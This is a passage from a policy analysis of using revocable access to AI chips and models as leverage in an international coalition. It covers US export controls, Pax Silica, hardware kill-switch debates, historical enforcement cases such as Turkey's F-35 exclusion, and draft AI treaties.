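Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such controls, then four more years before enough chips have them. If work started in January 2027, a coalition could begin to rely on them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want expiring licences to be part of a global "pause button" for AI training, but concede that not all measures requiring hardware changes are ready to deploy.

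### Security and sovereignty

Buyers may object to remote control long before it exists. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed "mature" technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator did not name the experts, but it mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

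The regulator had more reason to worry about tracking than about remote shutdown. Nvidia was privately demonstrating a location feature by the end of that year, but Ansari still classed remote shutdown as a research project in 2026. China had another reason to discourage purchases, since it was trying to rely less on foreign chips.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could stop equipment that hospitals and air-traffic controllers depend on. It compares such a switch to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read private messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip that others could have exploited.

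The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that software for checking a chip's location could not detect what the chip was computing. It says that under the bill, companies would run the checks themselves and inform the government only after confirming a diversion. This is a good answer on location checks, some of which Nvidia now requires itself. But the objection to remote disabling still stands, because a stolen code could stop a great many chips at once. With expiring licences, a fault at the licensing office could do the same by accident. Longer licences would give the office more time to recover, but they would also let a member that broke the rules keep using its chips for longer.

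The sovereignty objection would remain even if the switch were perfectly secure. A state that depends on AI for its hospitals or army may not want a foreign government to be able to turn that AI off. Ansari regards this as the main obstacle to remote disabling, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities by consent and cannot shut them down remotely.

Petrie and colleagues would let outsiders examine the whole design and could require several governments to agree before anyone changed the rules. They also describe how the same hardware could protect the member. A developer could install its model on sealed chips in another state, and that state could then use the model permanently but not copy or alter it. A coalition could use this method to make a basic level of service permanent and keep the rest revocable. Members might accept that more readily,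 but the coalition would have less to withdraw.

### How fast a frozen stock falls behind

A supplier that stops deliveries but cannot control the member's chips remotely has to wait for them to become outdated. Suppose that a member owns as much compute as the world's largest AI cluster on the day deliveries stop, and that the largest clusters grow 2.5-fold a year. After one year, the member would have 40 per cent (1 ÷ 2.5) as much compute as the largest cluster. The gap would widen faster if clusters grew as fast as the compute used to train leading models, which Ansari says has doubled about every six months, or roughly quadrupled each year.

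| Time since cut-off | Frozen stock, 2.5-fold growth | Frozen stock, fourfold growth | Rented access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 80% | 71% | 0% |
| One year | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| Two years | 16% | 6% | 0% |
| Three years | 6% | 2% | 0% |

A government that expects the dispute to end within a few months has little to fear from a halt in hardware deliveries. The supplier can restore rented access as quickly as it stopped it, so the member benefits as soon as it complies. A member that has missed two years of deliveries may wait much longer to catch up, because the factories' output may already be promised to other customers.

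The percentages measure the member's position relative to the leader, so they can overstate its loss. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can keep doing so with the same chips. Better methods also let developers get more from the same hardware every year, which Ansari describes as a threat to any policy that relies on limiting compute. A member that mainly wants to use AI may lose little for years, while one that wants to train the world's best models will feel the loss much sooner.

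Few members are likely to own a frontier-size stock. One with 5 per cent of the largest cluster's compute would drop to 2 per cent after a year, and might notice little difference if it had never planned to train a leading model. The example also assumes that the member cannot smuggle chips or buy them elsewhere, and that growth continues at the same rate. The figure of zero for rented access assumes that no other company will rent to the member.

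### What a substitute can replace

When a supplier withdraws access, a member loses only the difference in value between what the supplier provided and the best replacement. Suppose a hosted model is worth 100 a year to a member, and running another model on rented chips would be worth 85. A member cut off from the hosted model then loses 15 a year. The replacement could be an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download and run. The developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

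The best replacements may not be far behind the best hosted models. Ansari cites research that found Chinese models performing competitively within months of leading American releases. If a member loses its hosted model and switches to a free alternative that is four months behind, the loss would matter for defence against new cyberattacks but much less for translating documents.

A member that replaces the hosted model still needs computers to run the replacement. Suppose the same member would lose 20 if only its rented computing were withdrawn, because it could still use the hosted model. If it loses both, it has only a downloaded model and a few old computers, worth perhaps 10, so it loses 90 instead of 15 + 20 = 35. A coalition that withdraws one service at a time may therefore find the first penalty surprisingly weak. Members can protect themselves, for instance by buying enough chips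 to run an open-weight model at home.

China is the most obvious alternative source of chips, but experts disagree about how good its chips are. Some of the research that Ansari reviews puts Chinese manufacturing generations behind in key technologies, while another study finds that Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Supply may also be limited. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, which suggests that Chinese factories could not meet its needs.

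The behaviour of Chinese companies is probably better evidence. By August 2026 Nvidia had almost no revenue from selling chips to data centres in China, according to The Standard. Yet Chinese companies were still renting Nvidia chips abroad, and smugglers were still bringing them into China. So Chinese chips had apparently not fully replaced Nvidia's, and Chinese cloud companies probably had little top-quality capacity to spare for foreign customers. A country that only wanted to run existing models might still find Chinese cloud services good enough.

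Withdrawing computing access can also spur the development of better substitutes. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can speed up innovation in the rival country, while very loose ones allow persistent evasion. Cutting off one member also gives the others a reason to buy chips elsewhere before they have a dispute of their own.

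## What happened when partners' access to chips and models was restricted

The United States can block exports of most advanced AI chips, and since January 2025 it has changed the terms for friendly states several times. It justified the restrictions by citing the risk that chips or computing power would reach China, and did not accuse partner governments of breaking a promise. These cases are therefore good evidence of how governments react when a supplier tightens access, but weaker evidence of whether the threat of losing access would make them keep an agreement.

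### Three tiers of countries

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could import advanced chips without restriction. China, Russia, Iran and others faced an almost complete ban. About 150 countries in between needed permission and had a quota, which Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* puts at 50,000 advanced processors over three years. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of an AI model.

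The middle tier included several close American partners, such as Israel, Poland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Ukraine. It also split the EU, since France and Germany were exempt but Poland, Romania and Hungary were not. According to Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon*, the middle-tier countries all allowed Chinese investment in critical infrastructure and did not regulate exports to China. These policies are reasons to expect leaks, but they don't show that any of the countries had engaged in misconduct.

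Suppliers faced a limit too. A company with special US approval and based in a top-tier country could place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one country outside that tier. Amazon or Microsoft would have had to reconsider building large data centres in the Gulf or Israel, even if the host country had not used up its quota.

Israelis complained that they would need American permission to import processors that engineers in Israel had helped develop. In *New export regs may see Israel requiring a license*, Shilov quotes an industry source who expected delays to research, data centres and cloud services. Saudi Arabia and the UAE felt the rule ignored their special relations with Washington. Nvidia objected because it stood to lose sales.

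The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, calling it "overly complex" and "overly bureaucratic". The United States never enforced the rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Globes credits the cancellation to pressure from Nvidia, the most important US chipmaker, and from states that mattered to Trump. Middle-tier governments escaped the quota without having to tighten their controls on exports to China, because the new president disliked it and Nvidia was lobbying against it.

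### What Pax Silica promises

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Signatories intend to reduce "coercive dependencies", cooperate on screening investments, and use only data centres and networks that are free from the control of "countries of concern". They also recognise the importance of coordinating enforcement of their rules on sensitive technology. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pax Silica Declaration* (2025) is an official copy, and NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the full text.

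In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. The text does not define a trusted partner or promise anyone a specific number of chips. It has no breach clause, no procedure for suspension or expulsion, and no rule on withdrawal. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the text a "non-binding declaration of intent" that creates no new policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that it had no licensing requirements.

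A signatory therefore has little to lose under the declaration itself. The valuable benefit is the export licence, which the United States grants or refuses under its own law without asking the other signatories.

Pax Silica's light obligations probably made it easier to join. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American think tank, lists seven signatories at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global also names the Netherlands and the UAE. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine parties joined in June. A separate statement on AI opportunity had 35 signatories, so a country named in news about Pax Silica may not have signed the declaration.

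Elcano expected Pax Silica to separate allies from clients. Allies would help build the supply chain and get priority in a crisis, while clients could still buy chips, but on Washington's terms. Less than a year after the launch, a new American rule put Singapore, a founding signatory, under the same licence requirement as four countries that had apparently not signed.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

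The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. One part concerns Chinese customers of data centres anywhere in the world, and another concerns chips going to particular countries.

Under the first part, a data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold of about 750 Nvidia H100s. BIS expresses this as 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure that adds up the computing power of different chips. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, calls the threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence under its exception for small orders.

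At roughly a kilowatt per chip, 750 H100s need about 0.75 megawatts. Industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That is more than 900 times as much power, although much of it must go to ordinary cloud services that the rule does not cover.

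The duties continue after a chip is exported. Suppose a data centre in Thailand installs chips for Thai customers and two years later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission. The operator is responsible even if someone else imported the chips, and American operators are not exempt. The National Law Review (2026) adds that sellers must warn buyers about this duty at the time of sale.

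Sellers must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not explain, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An operator that keeps its customer list secret may struggle to buy more chips. The rule also covers customers from other countries if they train models for a Chinese company or supply it with models. But BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule's separate control on model weights and exempted computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

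These duties give Washington some control over chips that are already abroad, without a remote off-switch, but their legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. If a court ruled that BIS lacks this authority without the bill, the US would immediately lose much of this control.

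### Which countries need licences

The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. For everyone else, BIS decides case by case, considering American security, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A government can therefore improve its companies' chances by strengthening its controls and working more closely with BIS, but the published criteria include no standard that would guarantee a licence.

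The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Allies have no vote on the decision. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

Holland & Knight list the UAE as a sixth destination, but its licence requirement is older. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the group of Washington's closest export-control partners, yet still required a licence for AI chips unless the buyer was approved. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) says the approved buyers include Emirati government agencies and eight American companies. The Emirati AI company G42 and its cloud division, Core42, received approval for only 270 days.

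| State | Pax Silica | Access to American AI chips in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Signed at the launch | Licence needed, except for US-headquartered companies |
| Israel | Signed at the launch | Large deliveries planned, but new limits on Israeli chip designers |
| UAE | Member by June 2026 | No licence for approved buyers; G42 and Core42 approved until 6 April 2027 |
| Qatar | Member by June 2026 | 300,000 chips approved in November |
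| Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Not among the members named in June 2026 | Same as Singapore |

The June memberships come from The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), which lists 21 members. A few more countries had joined by August, so one of the four countries in the last row could have signed since June.

Israel can apparently buy American chips more easily than Israeli designers can get their own made. A chip factory or packaging company anywhere now needs an American licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Israeli companies cannot become authorized, because Israel is not in either of the qualifying country groups. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for companies without approved status. Yet two weeks after this licensing rule came out, Nvidia said that its partners planned to use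 more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, four times the three-year quota that the Diffusion Rule would have set.

Who owns the data centre seems to matter more than whether the host country signed the declaration. Up to 200,000 of Qatar's 300,000 chips will go to American-owned data centres there, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). In Singapore, an American company needs no licence while a Singaporean one does.

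A partner's help with unrelated matters can also affect its access to chips. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the UAE had carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. BIS cited the military partnership as well as the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. Critics suspect a further motive, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42, and others had agreed to invest $500 million in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Whichever reason mattered most, another government would struggle to tell which conduct earns access to chips.

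### Diversion to China and the partners' replies

BIS says the five countries present a higher-than-normal risk that chips will end up in China. Much of the recent suspicion concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and major Nvidia customer accused of diverting restricted chips. Chinese companies could also rent chips in Southeast Asia that they could not import. Preventing this makes sense if the aim is to limit China's computing power.

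But Washington had been inconsistent about the aim. In the same month as the Pax Silica launch, it authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in China itself. Elcano explains this as an attempt to earn money from older chips while keeping China a generation behind. Officials could also argue that they can supervise licensed sales but not smuggling. Still, a Malaysian data-centre owner might see little reason to turn away customers to whom Nvidia could legally sell.

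Singapore's ministries said they were studying the new US controls and exploring "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using the country to evade other countries' export controls.

Singapore's authorities began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, before they learned around June that BIS was also interested in the company. They then asked for American help in tracing servers. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said they got very little information from the American server maker Supermicro. Singapore still faced the licence requirement despite its investigation, but the investigation was unfinished and the United States may have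 wanted faster results.

Malaysia was more openly compliant. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "we will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country set, and expected the two sides to find common ground (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). He also played down the damage. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the curbs would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, assuming six months of disruption to data centres and a quarter of construction being postponed. That loss is manageable, but data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so the government had good reason to protect the industry.

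### What partners have changed

| Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Malaysian permits for American AI chips leaving the country | In force since July 2025 |
| Malaysian instruction to data centres not to serve blacklisted companies | Pledged |
| Malaysian duty for data centres to disclose chip imports and electricity use | Announced; bill expected in 2027 |
| Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed | Continuing |
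| G42's conversion into an American company | Exploratory talks reported |

Malaysia's permit rule is the clearest change in law. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* quotes an analyst who thought the trade ministry wanted to keep Malaysia from becoming a target of export controls. Malaysia had another motive, because Trump was threatening a 25 per cent tariff on its exports and had warned it about goods from third countries being shipped through Malaysia.

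The government could show few results from the permits. In November 2026, sixteen months after introducing them, the ministry was still checking with customs whether chips imported into Malaysia had left the country, and whether legally. It also had no details of data centres' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) explained that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators only rent out space and power, so they may not know who uses the machines.

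Malaysia was already expecting restrictions when it promised a disclosure law on 12 November, four days before BIS released its rule. On 10 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation. By the end of the month he was referring questions about a police investigation to another minister. The threat of restrictions probably hastened these changes, though news reports about Megaspeed were also embarrassing the government at the time.

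The new rule will take longer to put into practice. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially told it the requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Until then nobody can tell whether they will apply, drop those customers or move the work to chips that the United States does not control.

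Two companies in the UAE, G42 and Core42, have until 6 April 2027 to become "U.S. companies" or win renewed approval if they are to keep their licence-free access. Renewal depends partly on their record of compliance. Nobody outside the administration seems to know what becoming a US company involves. Export-control experts interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a clause. It could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake or putting sensitive business under a separate board.

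Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned. But June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its present status than to restructure. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has argued that the July upgrade will strengthen AI security. Because Core42 has an interest in the upgrade, an outside audit of where its chips are and who uses them would be more convincing than his assurance.

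### Hedging with the supplier's own products

Governments that want to depend less on Washington have few good alternatives for the most demanding work. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training models. A Gulf company could buy from AMD or Qualcomm instead, but their chips need the same American approvals. Switching suppliers would therefore protect it from a shortage at Nvidia but not from a decision by BIS.

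The UAE has responded partly by tying itself more closely to the United States. Its investment fund MGX has backed the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf will gain autonomy over time by becoming part of America's computing network. American companies that rely on Emirati money and electricity would have a reason to oppose a cut-off, much as Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule. But although this strategy gives the UAE more influence over whether it is cut off, it also leaves the country more exposed if that happens, because American regulators can easily reach machines in New York.

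The EU is trying to do both. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announces the EU's signature on 25 June, shortly after the Commission adopted a Technological Sovereignty Package that included a second Chips Act. European governments have wanted more chip factories since well before the American restrictions, so the package is only weak evidence of hedging against them. It is also far from producing a substitute. Elcano notes that the first Chips Act aimed to double Europe's share of world production to 20 per cent, and that Germany's largest project under that policy, an Intel factory promised more than €10 billion in subsidies, was cancelled.

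China could gain customers if access to American chips and models becomes less reliable. Elcano expects countries outside Pax Silica to buy Chinese hardware and adapt their systems to it, and Carnegie reports American concern that the UAE and India are already working with Chinese technology. Malaysia would be an obvious candidate to turn to Chinese suppliers, since it has many Chinese data-centre customers and was not among Pax Silica's named members in June. So far, though, its ministers have responded to the new rule by promising to comply and asking Washington what it requires.

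## Whether revocable compute works better than membership, and on what terms

Malaysia promised to comply with Washington's new chip rule although no treaty obliged it to and no other government had voted on the rule. The EU held hearings on Hungary for years without voting on a penalty. This difference is the best argument for revocable compute. A member uses up computing time month by month, so the supplier always has more to withhold, whereas a club has already granted the seat. The supplier can stop the service within minutes, and the member's allies have no vote to block it. A cutoff also prevents the member's companies and researchers from doing their work.

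In the first section's example, membership gave the club leverage of only 0.1 × 60 = 6 after entry. Suppose the same member rents computing that it values at 50 a year, and a breach has a 0.8 chance of ending its access. Leverage is then 0.8 × 50 = 40, which exceeds the compliance cost of 30. Compute looks far better than membership on these figures, but they assume that a member that follows the rules keeps its access.

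### When good conduct doesn't protect access

A supplier may also cut off a member that has done nothing wrong, because of a trade dispute, a change of president or a suspicion about one of its companies. If r is the chance of that, the member complies if

(p − r) × L ≥ C

Only the difference between p and r matters, because a government can remove only that part of the risk by obeying the rules.

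| Situation | p | r | L | (p − r) × L | Does the member comply when C = 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable supplier | 0.8 | 0 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Unreliable supplier | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50 | 25 | No |
| Reliable supplier, member has hedged | 0.8 | 0 | 25 | 20 | No |
| Unreliable supplier, member has hedged | 0.8 | 0.3 | 25 | 12.5 | No |

An unreliable supplier can punish breaches just as firmly and still lose the member's compliance, because the member may lose access even if it complies. With these values, r can rise to 0.2 before compliance fails. Hedging is harder to overcome, because once substitutes have halved the member's loss, even a perfectly reliable supplier that punished every breach would have leverage of only 25. The supplier would have to offer something more valuable or make the rules easier to follow.

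The table keeps p at 0.8 for every value of r. If a rule-breaker also faces the 0.3 risk of an unrelated cut-off, its total chance of losing access rises to 0.86 and leverage is 0.56 × 50 = 28, which is still not enough.

An unreliable supplier will probably also face hedging, since a member that fears a cut-off has good reason to look for substitutes. Singapore signed Pax Silica at its launch and still came under a licence requirement in November 2026, so other signatories can hardly assume that r is zero.

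Governments may join such a coalition anyway. With r at 0.3, a member that complies can expect 0.7 × 50 − 30 = 5, a member that breaks the rules can expect 0.2 × 50 = 10, and a government that stays out gets 0. A government would therefore join and cheat, so the coalition could learn very little about compliance from a long list of signatories.

### Credible threats and doubtful promises

A supplier that can cut off compute at any time, for any reason and without asking anyone, will easily convince members that it would punish a breach, but it will have much more trouble convincing them that they will keep access if they comply.

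Suppose full discretion gives p = 0.9 and r = 0.4. Leverage is 0.5 × 50 = 25. If the supplier instead agrees to act only after an independent panel has found a breach, some violators will go unpunished, so p might fall to 0.7. But unrelated cut-offs would become rare, and r might fall to 0.05. Leverage would then rise to 0.65 × 50 = 32.5, so the supplier would get more compliance even though it punished fewer breaches.

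Such an agreement needs something to hold the supplier to it, but a member that rents computing has none to withhold if the supplier breaks the agreement. The member also couldn't withhold computing if the supplier broke the coalition's other rules, for instance by training a larger model than the members had agreed to allow. Membership in a treaty body is better in this respect. The EU's Court, for example, can fine Germany as well as Hungary.

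A coalition could make the supplier deposit money with a neutral third party, who would pay it to any member that the supplier cut off without a finding of breach. This would make a wrongful cut-off more expensive and so reduce r. The deposit would not deter a rich supplier that had decided to break the coalition's most important rules.

### Turkey and the F-35

The United States developed the F-35 stealth fighter with partner countries. Turkey became a development partner in 2002, committed $175 million and planned to buy 100 aircraft, according to bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. Turkish companies made more than 900 of its components. Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*, puts their share of the programme's industrial work at six to seven per cent.

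In December 2017 Turkey finalised a deal to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, for an estimated $2.5 billion. The Pentagon argued that operating it alongside the F-35 could let Russia gather intelligence on the jet. In June 2018 the manufacturer nevertheless held a ceremony in Texas to hand over Turkey's first F-35, which probably made American warnings less believable, although the jet stayed in the United States for pilot training. That December Washington approved a possible sale of its own Patriot air-defence system, worth $3.5 billion, but Turkey went ahead with the Russian purchase.

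The first S-400 shipment arrived in Turkey on 12 July 2019. Five days later the Trump administration announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 programme. Turkey disputed the security argument and proposed a joint technical working group, which Washington rejected. The penalty was fast and large, and no other partner had to vote for it, but Turkey kept the S-400s for the next seven years.

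Turkey spent part of that time looking for substitutes. It signed an agreement for 20 Eurofighter Typhoons, won American approval to buy 40 new F-16s, and continued developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan. None of these has fully replaced the F-35. The F-16 package has moved slowly, and the Kaan programme faces problems with development and engine supply. Being a supplier did not protect Turkey either, because the Pentagon qualified other manufacturers and had largely phased out the Turkish contracts by 2022.

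Congress also wrote the condition for Turkey's return into the defence act for 2020, which prohibits the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it possesses the S-400. This demand is much clearer than the G7's call for Russia to change course, and it has limited what a friendly president can offer. Pamuk and Hayatsever (2026), in *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*, report that Trump promised in July 2026 to lift the US sanctions imposed in 2020 over the S-400 purchase. On 1 December he said Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the S-400s and would get the jets. The State Department told Newdick its position had not changed.

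By 3 December nobody had announced a buyer for Turkey's S-400s or a date for the transfer. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said Washington would have to verify a transfer first. Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia had come up as possible recipients, but Greece's defence minister said his Saudi counterpart had dismissed the idea. bianet reports that Russia's foreign minister claims a right to approve any transfer to a third country. If Russia has that right, it could prevent Turkey from complying. *US plan to allow Turkey back into F-35 jet scheme* (Hussain, 2026) describes Israel's opposition to Turkey's return. Turkey is hurrying because a Congress controlled by Democrats takes office on 3 January 2027, according to UNN's *Turkey is ready to get rid of Russian S-400s* (2026).

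The exclusion may have helped bring about Turkey's offer. Turkey is still short of modern fighters, and its defence minister calls a return to the programme one of its highest priorities. But he also says Turkey decided some time ago that it could give up the Russian system, and the offer came when a sympathetic president was in office. A penalty that takes seven years to produce an offer would be of little use against a state that could train a dangerous AI model in a few months.

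### Ukraine's six days without American intelligence

After Trump and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy clashed on television in the Oval Office in late February 2025, Washington froze military aid and then the intelligence sharing that Ukraine was using every day. The intelligence pause began on 5 March, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* (2025), though Okrainec (2025), in *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration*, dates it to 3 March. When the two governments met in Jeddah on 11 March, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States said it would lift the pause immediately.

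Ukraine gave way within about a week, long before it could have built or found a substitute. This is the best evidence in either case that withdrawing a service works faster than stopping deliveries of equipment. But the pause was only one source of pressure. Michigan Public (2025) notes that Washington had also frozen weapons deliveries, and Zelenskyy needed to repair his relations with Trump.

C was also small, because Ukraine gave up little by accepting the ceasefire unless Russia agreed to it too. According to the joint statement in The Independent's *US ends pause on intelligence and security assistance to Ukraine*, the ceasefire depended on Russia accepting it and implementing it at the same time. The episode doesn't show that the same pressure would have made Ukraine surrender territory.

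Ukraine had not broken any condition attached to the intelligence. The United States paused it to obtain something new, so other governments that rely on American services had reason to raise their estimate of r. The Belfer Center (2025) says the pause sent "shockwaves" through the foreign policy world. The pause got Washington a quick concession but may have reduced its leverage over every other recipient.

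### Enforcement terms in two AI proposals

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as a threat to everyone's survival. The draft bans the largest training runs and moves every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored sites. Only members may operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Access to advanced compute would therefore become a benefit of membership that a state would lose if it left.

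A member with a complaint notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If that doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council can investigate. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state surrender hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber-sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

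At first the Executive Council would consist only of the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. The draft does not exclude an accused member from the decision, so the Council could not formally penalize either country without that country's consent. This is even weaker than the EU's Article 7. But any member may take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council, if it has credible evidence and treats them as a last resort. The Council reviews the action afterwards, presumably by consensus again. So if either country suspected the other of cheating, its only options without the other's consent would be to protest, impose its own sanctions, or attack.

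Scher and colleagues accept this because they think even one violation could be fatal and force has to remain available. If they are right about the danger, the short deadlines make sense. For a club worried about somebody reselling computing time, the same deadlines would lead to hasty findings for no good reason.

The draft is much stricter about exit than ECOWAS was with the Sahel juntas. A member must give 12 months' notice, and in that time must send its large chip clusters out of the country or destroy them. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

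They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each install an off-switch in the other's data centres, or new chips could need approval from several governments to keep running. Mutual off-switches would let each superpower discipline the other, which ordinary supply arrangements do not. But a government that had decided to break the agreement could shut down its rival's chips first.

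*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) covers what to do when the evidence about compliance is unclear. The inspecting side, which could be another government, first asks for clarification and then concentrates its checks on the suspicious site or company. If doubts remain, it asks for more intrusive access, such as permission for its own staff to read the developer's code. In an emergency, it can demand that the member switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. It can also impose a partial penalty, or a full penalty with some probability, to stop members from committing a series of small violations that nobody can prove.

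Suppose each small violation is worth 6 to a member, and the evidence is never conclusive. A club that acts only on proof never penalises the member, who gains 30 from five violations. Now suppose the club can withdraw a fifth of an allocation worth 50, so the member loses 10 each time, and that it does this after 70 per cent of violations and 5 per cent of innocent incidents. The club's leverage is the expected loss that a violation adds, which is (0.7 − 0.05) × 10 = 6.5, slightly more than the 6 the member gains.

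A designer would need both the deadlines and final penalty in Scher and colleagues' draft and the middle steps that Baker and colleagues describe for suspicion that falls short of proof. The draft says little about such suspicion, and Baker and colleagues do not settle who should vote on the middle steps or how long each should take.

Baker and colleagues also worry that whoever controls chips remotely could abuse that power. They suggest requiring approval by several parties. They also suggest letting the member's own chips issue the licences that keep its hardware running, while the coalition only monitors. Under this second arrangement, the coalition would give up the power to cut the member off but would still learn about large violations.

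### Reversing the veto: the Iran snapback

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran through Resolution 2231. Because Russia and China might later veto any attempt to restore the sanctions, the resolution made the relief lapse if Iran was accused of a breach, unless the Council voted to keep it. A veto of that vote would therefore bring the sanctions back instead of protecting Iran.

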